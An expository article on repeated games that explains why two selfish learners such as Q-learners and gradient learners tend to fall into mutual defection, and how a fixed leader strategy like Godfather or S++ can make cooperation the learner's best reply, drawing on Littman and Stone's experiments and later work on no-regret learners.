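# Selfish learners in repeated games: why both can end up worse off, and how one learner can align the other's incentives

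## Repeated games, selfish learners and the condition for cooperation to pay

In a repeated game, the same two players play a game many times, and each can react to what the other did before. Economists and biologists use such games to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate, and computer scientists use them to test programs that must learn while interacting with each other. A selfish learner changes how it plays only to raise its own payoff, and treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. When their interests partly conflict, two selfish learners often end up with less than both could have had. One learner can sometimes prevent this by acting in a way that makes cooperation the most profitable behavior for the other to learn. In the simplest case, a single inequality determines whether this works.

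### The games

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The best-known values, in that order, are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments. With these values, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better either way. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

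The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with simpler arithmetic. Each player either cooperates, which means giving up an amount c so that the opponent receives a larger benefit b, or defects, which means doing nothing.

| Player's move | Opponent's move | Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Donation game (b = 2, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 |
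| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

In the donation game, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the opponent's cooperation always raises it by 2. With Axelrod's numbers, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. Most of the simple results below depend on the donation game's constant reduction and become more complicated without it.

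Other orderings of the four payoffs create different conflicts. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but defecting is safer for a player who doubts that the opponent will cooperate. In chicken, also called snowdrift (T > R > S > P), mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and each player hopes the other will cooperate. In the hero game (S > T > R ≥ P), the players do best by choosing different moves, and a player who switches from joint cooperation to defection raises both payoffs, but the opponent's more. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) tested learners in all of these games in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*.

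### Strategies and what they earn

If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The usual model therefore has no known last round. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the discount factor, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. δ can also represent patience, with a payoff in the next round worth δ times the same payoff now. A player's score is the discounted average, (1 − δ) × (first payoff + δ × second + δ² × third + ...). "Little discounting" means δ is close to 1.

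A strategy in a repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far, but memory-one strategies use only the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating define such a strategy, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first). The memory-one strategy tit-for-tat, Anatol Rapoport's winning entry in Axelrod's tournament, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so its first probability is 1 and the other four are (1, 0, 1, 0). For always defect, all five are 0. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (R or T) and switches after a bad one, so its last four are (1, 0, 0, 1).

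Two memory-one strategies together determine both players' payoffs, and the calculation is short. Call the players X and Y, with probabilities p and q. Suppose X has just cooperated and Y has just defected, so that the game is in state CD. X now cooperates with probability p(CD). Y saw the same round from the other side, as its own defection against a cooperator, so it cooperates with probability q(DC). The next state is therefore CC with probability p(CD) × q(DC), CD with probability p(CD) × (1 − q(DC)), and so on for the other two. Doing this from all four states gives a four-by-four table M of transition probabilities, a Markov chain. The opening moves give the starting distribution v, and X's discounted average payoff is

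(1 − δ) v (I − δM)⁻¹ · (R, S, T, P),

where I is the identity matrix. To get Y's payoff, swap S and T. McAvoy and colleagues used this formula with a discount factor of 0.999, or about a thousand rounds per game.

When moves sometimes go wrong, a pair of win-stay, lose-shift players does better than a pair of tit-for-tat players. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 3 a round each in Axelrod's game. If each move has a tiny chance of going wrong, one slip starts a long run of retaliation that only another slip can end. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) calculate in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the pair then spends a quarter of its rounds, in the long run, in each of the four combinations of moves, which gives each player an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover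 from a slip within a few rounds and lose almost nothing.

### Many equilibria, and no word on which

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a fixed strategy of the opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Repetition adds others. Against tit-for-tat in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round. A player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 forever, a discounted average of 5 − 4δ. A player who alternates, starting with defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, an average of 5/(1 + δ). Always cooperating beats always defecting when δ exceeds 1/2 and beats alternating when δ exceeds 2/3, so above 2/3 two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. In the donation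 game, both thresholds are δ = 1/2, which is c/b.

Two memory-one strategies form an equilibrium if neither player gains by switching to any of the 32 memory-one strategies that never randomise, so only finitely many alternatives need checking (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026, *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*).

The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, shows how many equilibria there are. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player more than its security level, is the result of some Nash equilibrium. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma that is P, since a player who always defects can never do worse than mutual defection.

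The possible equilibria include good outcomes and rather bad ones. Suppose that in the donation game one player cooperates in every round and the other in six rounds out of ten. The first earns an average of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 a round and the second earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Both are above the security level of 0, so a threat to defect forever after any deviation can sustain this unequal arrangement. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, since LaPorte and colleagues found that its existence depends on the four payoffs and not on δ.

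The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study learning because equilibrium analysis cannot single out one of the many possible outcomes. Doing so requires an account of how the players get from their starting point to the outcome.

### Three kinds of selfish learner

Q-learning needs the least information. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and each move a. The number estimates the discounted total that the learner will collect if it makes move a in situation s and plays well afterwards. After each round, having received payoff r and arrived in a new situation s′, the learner corrects one entry:

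Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum runs over the moves a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate (the payoff plus the discounted value of the best next move) and the table's current entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the learner closes in one update. Most Q-learners choose moves by the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the move with the highest entry. Without the random moves, a learner might never try cooperation and so never find out what payoff it brings.

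The situation s is usually the outcome of the last round. A learner that doesn't remember even that outcome cannot record in its table that cooperating now leads to cooperation next time.

The second kind of learner adjusts its cooperation probabilities directly, by gradient ascent. It works out how a small change in each probability would affect its discounted payoff, then moves them all a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such a player a "naive learner" and write the rule as new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of own payoff. A learner that knows both strategies can compute the gradient exactly; otherwise it has to estimate it from rounds it has played.

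The third kind of learner uses trial and error. In McAvoy and colleagues' version, the learner picks one of its five probabilities, shifts it by a random amount of at most 0.1, and keeps the change if its payoff against the opponent's current strategy goes up. It doesn't need to know any slopes, but it must reliably judge which of two strategies gives it a higher payoff.

These rules differ in speed and in the information they require. But each favors whatever gives the learner a higher payoff against the opponent as it is now (or, for the Q-learner, as it has recently been), without accounting for what the opponent will learn as a result.

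### When cooperation pays

Suppose the opponent responds only to the learner's previous move, cooperating with probability x if the learner cooperated and with probability y if the learner defected. Game theorists call this a reactive strategy. Tit-for-tat has x = 1 and y = 0. Generous tit-for-tat has x = 1 and some y above 0, so it forgives some defections.

Now let a learner in the donation game consider cooperating in one particular round instead of defecting, with all its later moves left as they were. Cooperating costs c at once. It raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round from y to x, which is worth b(x − y) a round later, or δb(x − y) today. After that the effect is gone, because the opponent's following move depends on the learner's next move, and that one hasn't changed. So cooperating pays exactly when δb(x − y) is larger than c, or

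δ(x − y) > c/b.

This condition doesn't depend on the learner's own habits or the current state of play. If cooperating is worthwhile in one round, it is worthwhile in every round, so the best response is to cooperate always or never. Kim and colleagues reach the same result for the case without discounting by differentiating the payoff formula. Wolfe and Plotkin's version is perhaps the clearest. If the learner cooperates in a fraction f of all rounds, the opponent cooperates in a fraction y + (x − y)f. The learner's average payoff is then by + [b(x − y) − c]f, a straight line in f that either rises or falls.

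When δ(x − y) = c/b, the line is flat and the learner earns the same whatever it does. Strategies that fix the opponent's payoff in this way are called equalizers. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal give the general conditions for them, and putting the donation game's payoffs into their equations yields the same equality.

Against an opponent who always returns cooperation (x = 1), cooperation pays only if the opponent's forgiveness, y, stays below 1 − c/(δb). Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) derive this limit in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* and note that, since y cannot be negative, cooperation can be stable only if δ exceeds c/b. With b = 2, c = 1 and hardly any discounting, the opponent can forgive up to half of all defections before defecting becomes the better reply.

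Even a cleverer learner with a long memory would be subject to the inequality. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proved that, in undiscounted games, a learner gains nothing by taking into account any part of the history that its opponent ignores. So against an opponent who reacts only to the learner's last move, some best response also depends only on that move.

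The inequality is specific to the donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learner may do better by alternating than by always cooperating or always defecting, and an opponent with x = 1 can then forgive only one defection in three if cooperation is still to pay (again with little discounting). The inequality also assumes that the opponent disregards its own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't, so the value of cooperating with it depends on what happened the round before. The result is still similar, since Kim and colleagues find that this strategy is a best response to itself as long as c/b is at most 1/2.

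With b = 2, c = 1 and δ near 1, the condition requires x − y to exceed 1/2. If x and y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, every opponent is a point in a unit square, and the points that satisfy the condition fill a corner triangle with two sides of length 1/2. The triangle's area is 1/8, so only one random opponent in eight gives a selfish learner a reason to cooperate. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) calls this triangle the cooperative region, and its formula for the region's size amounts to (1 − c/b)²/2 of the square. Raising the benefit to four times the cost enlarges the region to about 28%. The share is always below half, because x must be larger than y. Discounting shrinks it quickly: at b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.75 the share is 1 in 18, and at δ = 0.5 it is zero.

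### The trap

Two selfish learners start out playing more or less at random, so each one's next move depends little on the other's last move. In Axelrod's game, cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, which both learners quickly discover. For two reactive players with random x and y in the donation game, the chance that both begin with a reason to cooperate is only 1 in 64.

Once both selfish learners have learned to defect, they don't learn to cooperate again. Either would want to cooperate only if the other rewarded cooperation, that is, had a high x, and the gradient Wolfe and Plotkin give for reactive strategies shows why no selfish learner moves that way. The pressure on a learner's own x is proportional to how often the opponent cooperates, because a rule for answering cooperation affects the learner's payoff only if there is some cooperation to answer. The pressure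 on its own y is proportional to how often the opponent defects. Both pressures have the sign of b(x − y) − c, where x and y are now the opponent's, and that sign is negative against a player who always defects. With an error rate of one in a thousand, both pressures are still negative, and the one on the learner's willingness to reward cooperation is 999 times weaker than the one on its willingness to forgive.

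A defector's partner therefore has no selfish reason to start rewarding cooperation. Doing so would help if the defector noticed and changed, but a selfish learner treats its opponent as fixed and never counts that benefit. The Q-learner and the random tinkerer are stuck for much the same reason. The Q-learner hardly ever visits the table entries for "the opponent just cooperated", and the random tinkerer finds that changing its reply to cooperation barely affects its payoff. In simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, only about 6% of selfish pairs with random starting strategies ended in mutual cooperation.

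A player that computes its best response exactly and switches to it at once does no better. Kim and colleagues listed the best response to each of the 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise. With occasional errors, the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. The best response to that is to always defect, and the best response to constant defection is also to always defect. When c/b is between 1/3 and 1/2, following the chain of best responses from 13 of the 16 strategies leads to constant defection. A player who learns to cooperate unconditionally removes the other's reason to cooperate, because x = y = 1 and so x − y = 0.

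LaPorte and Nowak describe a similar but more gradual process, in which a whole population shares one reactive strategy and shifts it in small steps in whichever direction gives a higher payoff. Outside the cooperative region, x and y both fall, and the population ends without cooperation. Inside it, both rise until x reaches 1, where the population settles on some version of generous tit-for-tat, with y anywhere above 0 and up to the forgiveness limit. The population never crosses the region's border.

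Large groups can escape the trap. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners, each playing all the others, with c/b = 1/2. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied widely, it ended in generous tit-for-tat. Forgiveness collapsed in both cases, but in the varied population the slowest learners still had a high x afterward, and there were enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile for the rest. A single pair has no such group of slow learners. Adding random noise to the updates also kept the large population with equal learning rates from ending in constant defection, while an isolated pair of noisy learners still settled on mutual defection.

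### The lever

The same inequality also shows how one player can get both out of mutual defection. A learner's opponent chooses x and y, and so sets the learner's incentive to cooperate. If the opponent sticks to tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns the learner 1 more per round than steady defection (with b = 2, c = 1 and little discounting). With x = 1 and y = 1/4, the difference is 1/2. A selfish learner facing such an opponent will find that cooperating earns it more as long as it tries cooperating now and then, even if it has no goodwill and doesn't understand what is going on.

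The player who sets the incentive must hold x and y steady while the opponent learns, which a selfish learner would not do. Early on, selfish adjustment would lower x. Later, once the opponent cooperates every time, it would favour taking advantage of the opponent. The player need not lose much by holding x and y steady, because with y = 0 it gives nothing to an opponent who only defects. But the player has to know something about the opponent, since the b, c and δ in the inequality are the opponent's. If the opponent's discount factor is below c/b, no choice of x and y will work, because x − y cannot exceed 1.

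The inequality only requires a wide enough gap between x and y, so it also doesn't determine how the players split the gains. With y = 0, the opponent's best response is full cooperation whether x is 1 or 0.6. When x = 1, both players earn 1 a round. When x = 0.6, the opponent earns 0.2 a round and the player who set x and y earns 1.4, the same division as in the lopsided equilibrium above.

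## Q-learners against two fixed leaders: the 2001 experiments of Littman and Stone

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone, two computer scientists at AT&T Labs Research, paired Q-learners with opponents that followed a fixed strategy, to find out whether such an opponent could make cooperation worth learning. They had auctions in mind. The US government sells radio spectrum by auctioning many licenses at once, and the law forbids bidders from agreeing on who gets what. But if a rival competes for a license that a bidder wants, the bidder can retaliate by driving up the price of a license the rival wants.

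Littman and Stone turn this into a small game. Two bidders value each of two items at $4, and each bids either on its own item only or on both. An uncontested item sells for $1. A contested item sells for $3, and the winner is picked at random. If both bid only on their own items, each makes $3. If both bid on both items, each makes $1 on average. If only one bids on both, it makes $3.50 on average and the other makes $0.50. The auction is a prisoner's dilemma in which bidding only on one's own item is cooperation.

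They call selfish learners followers. A leader chooses its behavior in view of how a follower will adapt.

### The four players

Both followers are Q-learners. Q0 has no memory, so its table has two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Q1 remembers its own last move, so its table has four entries, one for each combination of last move and next move. Neither remembers the opponent's moves.

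The first leader, Bully, makes the same move in every round. It calculates the follower's best reply to each possible move, then picks the move that gives it the highest payoff against that reply. Economists call a player who commits to a move in this way a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg.

A player can sometimes do better by committing to a move that is worse against every reply. Powers and Shoham (2005) give an example in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, where a player chooses Up or Down and the opponent chooses Left or Right. Down gives the player 1 more than Up whatever the opponent does. But the opponent's best reply to Down is Left, which gives the player 2 and the opponent 1. The best reply to Up is Right, which gives the player 3 and the opponent 2. So the player gets more by sticking to Up, and in this game the opponent does too. A selfish learner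 would switch to Down once the opponent had learned Right, because it would then get 4 until the opponent switched to Left.

Godfather, the other leader, looks for a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels, and starts by playing its half of the pair. Whenever the opponent plays the other half, Godfather plays its half again in the next round. Otherwise it punishes the opponent with the move that holds the opponent to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is tit-for-tat. In chicken, Godfather also answers defection with defection, even though against a persistent defector this gives it only 1 and giving in would give it 1.5.

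Both leaders need the follower's payoffs as well as their own. They don't need its learning rate or any other detail of how it learns, only the assumption that it will end up playing a best response.

Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times. Each run lasted 30,000 rounds, and they scored the last 5,000. The learners had a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and they picked a random move in one round out of ten. Half of those random moves matched the move the learner already preferred, so it departed from its preference in about one round in twenty.

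### What they earned

In every game, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 2 in the assurance game (another name for the stag hunt), 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3.5 in chicken, while the cooperator got 0, 0 and 1.5 respectively. The table gives the average payoff per round of the player named first.

| Pairing | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
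|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 against Q0 | 1.431 | 1.179 | 2.452 |
| Q1 against Q1 | 1.662 | 1.204 | 2.868 |
| Bully against Q0 | 2.850 | 1.202 | 3.375 |
| Bully against Q1 | 2.850 | 1.198 | 3.374 |
| Godfather against Q0 | 1.387 | 1.383 | 2.849 |
| Godfather against Q1 | 2.805 | 2.947 | 2.948 |

A fourth game, deadlock, needed no leader. Cooperating is the better move there whatever the opponent does, and every pair cooperated.

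In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners earn about 1.2 each. Steady mutual defection with this much random exploration would give 1.15, so they hardly cooperate. Godfather earns 2.947 against Q1, and Q1 earns practically the same. When Q1 defects at random, Godfather gets 0 in that round. Godfather then defects in the next round and usually gets 5, because Q1 has gone back to cooperating. Q1 gets the same two payoffs in the opposite order. So Q1 also earns more than twice what it would against another learner, and Godfather does not exploit it.

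Q1 has only a small incentive to keep cooperating. Godfather's next move depends only on Q1's last move, which Q1 remembers, so Q1's table can settle on correct values. Cooperating after cooperation is worth 30, which is 3 a round forever at a discount factor of 0.9. Defecting after cooperation is worth 29.3. Q1 gets 5 immediately, and its best option after that is to accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation, which is worth 27, or 24.3 after discounting.

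### Why Q0 can't link the punishment to its own move

Q0 cannot record that delayed loss. Both of its moves lead back to the same situation, so expected future payoffs add the same amount to both entries, which therefore differ only in immediate payoff.

When Q0 has been cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma except for random moves, Godfather cooperates in 19 rounds out of 20, so Q0 averages 4.80 when it defects and 2.85 when it cooperates. Godfather punishes a defection one round later, when Q0 has usually gone back to cooperating, so the payoff of 0 lowers the entry for cooperation. Defection also looks better when Q0 has mostly been defecting, because it then brings 1.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for cooperation.

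Godfather still averaged 1.383 against Q0, above the 1.15 of steady mutual defection, and the result varied a lot from run to run. Littman and Stone conclude that Godfather sometimes got Q0 to cooperate, but not reliably.

Two Q0 learners in the assurance game settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and both are stable. The average of 1.431 is consistent with about a quarter of the runs ending in cooperation. Godfather, which relies on a threat, does no better against Q0, because it copies whatever Q0 is already doing and so reinforces either habit. Bully does far better by simply cooperating in every round. Q0 then earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, a difference that even a learner without memory can discover.

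### Where Bully wins, and what two Bullies do to each other

In chicken, Bully always defects. The learner's best reply is to cooperate, which earns it 1.5 a round instead of 1. Bully earns about 3.37 a round and the learner about 1.47, slightly less than the 1.5 it could have guaranteed itself by never exploring. If the leader played Godfather instead, it would earn about 0.43 less a round, and the learner would earn about 1.47 more, doubling its payoff.

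Bully fails in the prisoner's dilemma because it always plays the same move and so can't reward cooperation (in the cooperation condition, x = y). The follower defects whatever Bully does, so Bully defects too.

Bully's high score in chicken depends on an opponent that gives in. Two Bullies would both defect forever and get 1 each, less than either could have guaranteed itself, while two Godfathers would cooperate. Littman and Stone worked this out without running the matches, and it is why they think Godfather may be the safer choice in chicken.

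In chicken, if a player can convince its opponent that it will never back down, the opponent does best to yield, so a player benefits from seeming too stupid to learn. Two clever players might each postpone learning for as long as possible, which is itself a game of chicken. Littman and Stone also point out that a follower may gain from convincing a leader that it wouldn't understand a threat, since the leader then has no reason to make one.

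### The cooperation nobody had built in

In chicken, most pairs of learners ended with one player defecting and the other giving in, and the defector varied from run to run. This gives an average payoff near 2.5 with a large spread. Two Q1 learners, however, averaged 2.868, with a standard deviation across runs of only 0.015. Two players who always cooperated except when exploring would have averaged 2.95 at the same exploration rate, so the Q1 pairs must have cooperated most of the time.

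Littman and Stone hadn't expected this. Q1 doesn't remember the opponent's move, so it can't follow a rule such as "defect if the other defected". Theory doesn't predict where such a pair will end up, either. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) notes that Q-learning would converge to a best response if the opponents' strategies stayed fixed, but isn't guaranteed to when everyone is learning.

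Littman and Stone's explanation, which they call preliminary, is that cooperation keeps breaking down and recovering. One learner tries defection and at first gets a higher payoff. Then the opponent adapts, the payoff drops, and the learner returns to cooperation until it has "forgotten" why defection was bad. The cycle takes a few dozen rounds. The opponent's relearning therefore discourages defection as a threat would, although neither learner's strategy includes one.

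Godfather's surprisingly good score against Q0 in chicken, 2.849, seems to come from the same kind of cycle. When Q0 mostly cooperates, defecting averages 3.38 and cooperating 2.93. When it mostly defects, cooperating averages 1.58 and defecting 1.13. Q0 keeps switching because the move it plays less often has the higher average payoff. It probably spends most of its time cooperating because of how the table updates. While Q0 cooperates, the entry for defection changes only on the occasional random defection, so it takes a while to overtake the entry for cooperation. Once Q0 switches to defection, it updates that entry every round, and punishment soon lowers it.

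In the prisoner's dilemma, the same two types of learner ended up in mutual defection, so this accidental cooperation depends on the game. It may also depend on the learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate, since Littman and Stone tried only one setting of each.

### Choosing between leading and following

The best pairings had one leader and one follower, which is little help to a player who doesn't know what it is facing. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed three requirements for a program in that position:

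- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent from a class named in advance, it earns nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, it earns at least about its security level.
- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns about as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

It must also get there within a reasonable number of rounds.

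Their own program starts by playing a version of Bully that can randomize its moves. If the opponent's behavior looks fixed, the program switches to a best response. If the opponent is giving in, it stays with Bully. Otherwise, it plays a best response to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff falls too low, it switches to the safest strategy. In a tournament across many kinds of games, it earned more than the other programs against nearly every opponent, but it always gave way to Bully in games like chicken. The two versions of Bully in the tournament finished near the bottom when each played a copy of itself.

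They could guarantee a near-best response only against players whose move probabilities never change, which excluded even tit-for-tat. A year later Powers and Shoham extended the guarantee to opponents that react to a limited number of past rounds, with a program called Manipulator that opens as a version of Godfather. The extension needed a restriction, which they explain with two opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One always cooperates, and the other cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A player can tell them apart only by defecting once, which ends any chance of mutual cooperation with the second, so no program can do as well as possible against both.

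In their experiments, plain Godfather beat Manipulator in the prisoner's dilemma. It didn't explore, so its signal to opponents was clearer, and it gave them more time to start cooperating. The same persistence hurt it in games where a player has to adapt to the other's choice.

These programs all require the opponent's payoffs as input. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed, a relative of Q-learning that works without them. M-Qubed keeps track of both players' last moves and starts with every table entry at the highest value the game could yield. An entry falls only when results are worse than it predicts, so the learner keeps trying alternatives until one yields what the table still predicts. As its losses relative to its security level build up, it shifts toward the strategy that guarantees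 that level.

The optimism mattered most. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, a version without it would almost have disappeared from games with common or partly conflicting interests. The full M-Qubed had the highest average payoff of 17 learning programs across 12 games, each lasting 300,000 rounds. It also ranked first in the prisoner's dilemma, but its average there was only 0.301, on a scale where mutual defection yields 0.2 and mutual cooperation 0.6. Most of its opponents in that game weren't learning to cooperate. It came eighth in chicken and did worse still in two other games where insisting on one's favorite outcome is rewarded.

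M-Qubed can take thousands of rounds to learn. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, got faster results by giving a program, S++, ready-made strategies to choose from. Before play starts, S++ computes a set of possible bargains between the players. From these it builds leader strategies, which offer a bargain and punish departures from it, and follower strategies, which accept one. It starts with a high payoff target and considers only strategies that could meet it. As its actual payoffs fall short, it lowers the target, and more modest strategies become eligible.

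Crandall also tested what happens when players misjudge each other's payoffs, a practical problem for any leader. When he added random errors to the players' estimates, Bully, Godfather and both versions of Manipulator earned clearly less, while S++ lost little. A mistaken estimate can lead Godfather to make an offer that its opponent has no reason to accept, but S++ can try other bargains.

### Playing with people

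Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of these programs in *Cooperating with machines*. They compared 25 programs on all 144 types of two-player, two-move games, repeated for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the programs by six measures, including average payoff, worst result and success in simulated evolution, and S++ came first overall.

Bully came third, M-Qubed eleventh and a generalized Godfather sixteenth. By then Bully no longer just repeated one move, as it had in 2001. In Crandall's earlier comparison it already demanded whichever enforceable bargain gave it the highest payoff, and punished partners that refused. In the longest games, Bully had the highest average payoff of all 25 programs but ranked twentieth by worst result. Godfather did well in prisoner's dilemmas but less well in other games, because it doesn't adjust to its partner. Its perfect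 record with Q1 in 2001 came from four games and a partner that suited it well.

S++ was much less successful with people. In a first study, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with other people didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues suspected that this was because the players couldn't talk to each other, so they built S#, which is S++ with the ability to send and respond to messages from a fixed list.

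S#'s messages follow from the strategy it is currently using. When it acts as a leader, it proposes a bargain and threatens to punish its partner for breaking it. It praises a partner who complies. If the partner profits from breaking the bargain, S# announces the punishment, carries it out and then says that it forgives the partner. To protect itself, S# listens less to a partner who breaks their own proposals, and goes silent when the partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals.

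Three studies with S# involved 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 participants played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a third game through a computer that hid whether the partner was a person or a program. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Even so, participants rated S# about as intelligent as human partners and about as clear in its intentions, and many couldn't tell that it was a program.

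Two copies of S# cooperated more often than any pair that included a person. Without messages, two copies did about as well as people who could send them. Crandall and colleagues attributed much of the difference to two human habits. Many participants defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and many broke promises made in messages. The researchers estimated that pairs of people without these habits would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#, assuming the rest of their behavior stayed the same.

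So the leader's threats and offers influenced people mainly when it could put them into words. The later study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* also reports that without verbal communication, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people, though it does much better with copies of itself.

### What has replaced them

Researchers have mostly replaced these programs' hand-built menus of strategies with learners that work out, or learn from experience, how their behavior changes the opponent's learning. Language models can write their own messages, so a program no longer needs a fixed list of them to negotiate.

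Littman and Stone suspected, but did not establish, that a player could do better than tit-for-tat against Q0 by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for a few rounds, and then returning to cooperation. Such a player would need to know the learner's exact update rule and settings. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) calculate how much a player with that knowledge can gain. They treat the values in the learner's table as the state of a system that the player controls through its moves. Because those values vary continuously, the researchers round them to a finite grid so that they can solve the problem.

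The other question was how to lead an opponent whose payoffs are unknown. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the leader commits to an entire learning algorithm, whereas Bully commits to a single move. The leader knows only how likely the opponent is to have various payoffs. The opponent knows the algorithm and plans its whole sequence of moves against it, so the leader has to choose an algorithm that does well even against such planning.

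## Steering a learner that has a no-regret guarantee

Some learning algorithms have a proven limit on how badly they can do, whatever the opponent does. A player who knows only that its opponent has such a guarantee can work out a good deal about how to steer it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the guarantee forces the learner to defect, so the player cannot steer it toward cooperation.

### External regret

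The guarantee limits the learner's external regret. After n rounds, this is the most the learner could have earned by playing the same move every round, with the opponent's moves held fixed, minus what it actually earned. A learner is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than n against every possible opponent, which means its regret per round shrinks toward zero.

A well-known no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. For each move, it keeps a running total of what the learner would have earned by playing that move in every round so far. It then picks each move with probability proportional to exp(η × total), where the step size η sets how fast it shifts toward the move with the highest total. With m moves, payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = √(ln m / n), its regret over n rounds is at most about √(n ln m). *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues,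 2025) gives this bound. With two moves, the bound is about 83 after 10,000 rounds and 833 after a million.

### Why a no-regret learner defects

Suppose a learner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated in k rounds. Keep the opponent's moves fixed and change all of the learner's moves to defection. In each of those k rounds the learner would have earned T − R more if the opponent cooperated, and P − S more if the opponent defected. In the other rounds nothing changes. So if g is the smaller of T − R and P − S, constant defection would have earned at least g × k more than the learner did. Its regret is therefore at least g × k, which means that

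k ≤ regret / g.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so g = 1. A learner with a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds cooperated in at most 200 of them, or 2%. Its opponent earned at most 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each of the others, so it averaged at most 1.08 per round.

Multiplicative weights can come very close to its regret bound. With payoffs as high as 5, that bound is five times larger, about 416. Against an opponent that always defects, the algorithm cooperates about 416 times in 10,000 rounds, nearly all in the first 2,000.

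The proof doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so tit-for-tat doesn't help. Suppose a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat for 10,000 rounds and earns 30,000. The opponent cooperates in every round, and constant defection against those same moves would have earned 50,000, so the learner's external regret is 20,000. But tit-for-tat would have responded to constant defection by defecting, so the learner would actually have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 10,004 in total. External regret leaves out the effect of a move on the opponent's next move, just as the memoryless Q0 learner's table did.

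### Counting the opponent's reaction

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed policy regret as a remedy in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing a single move from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted. In the example above, steady cooperation has zero policy regret.

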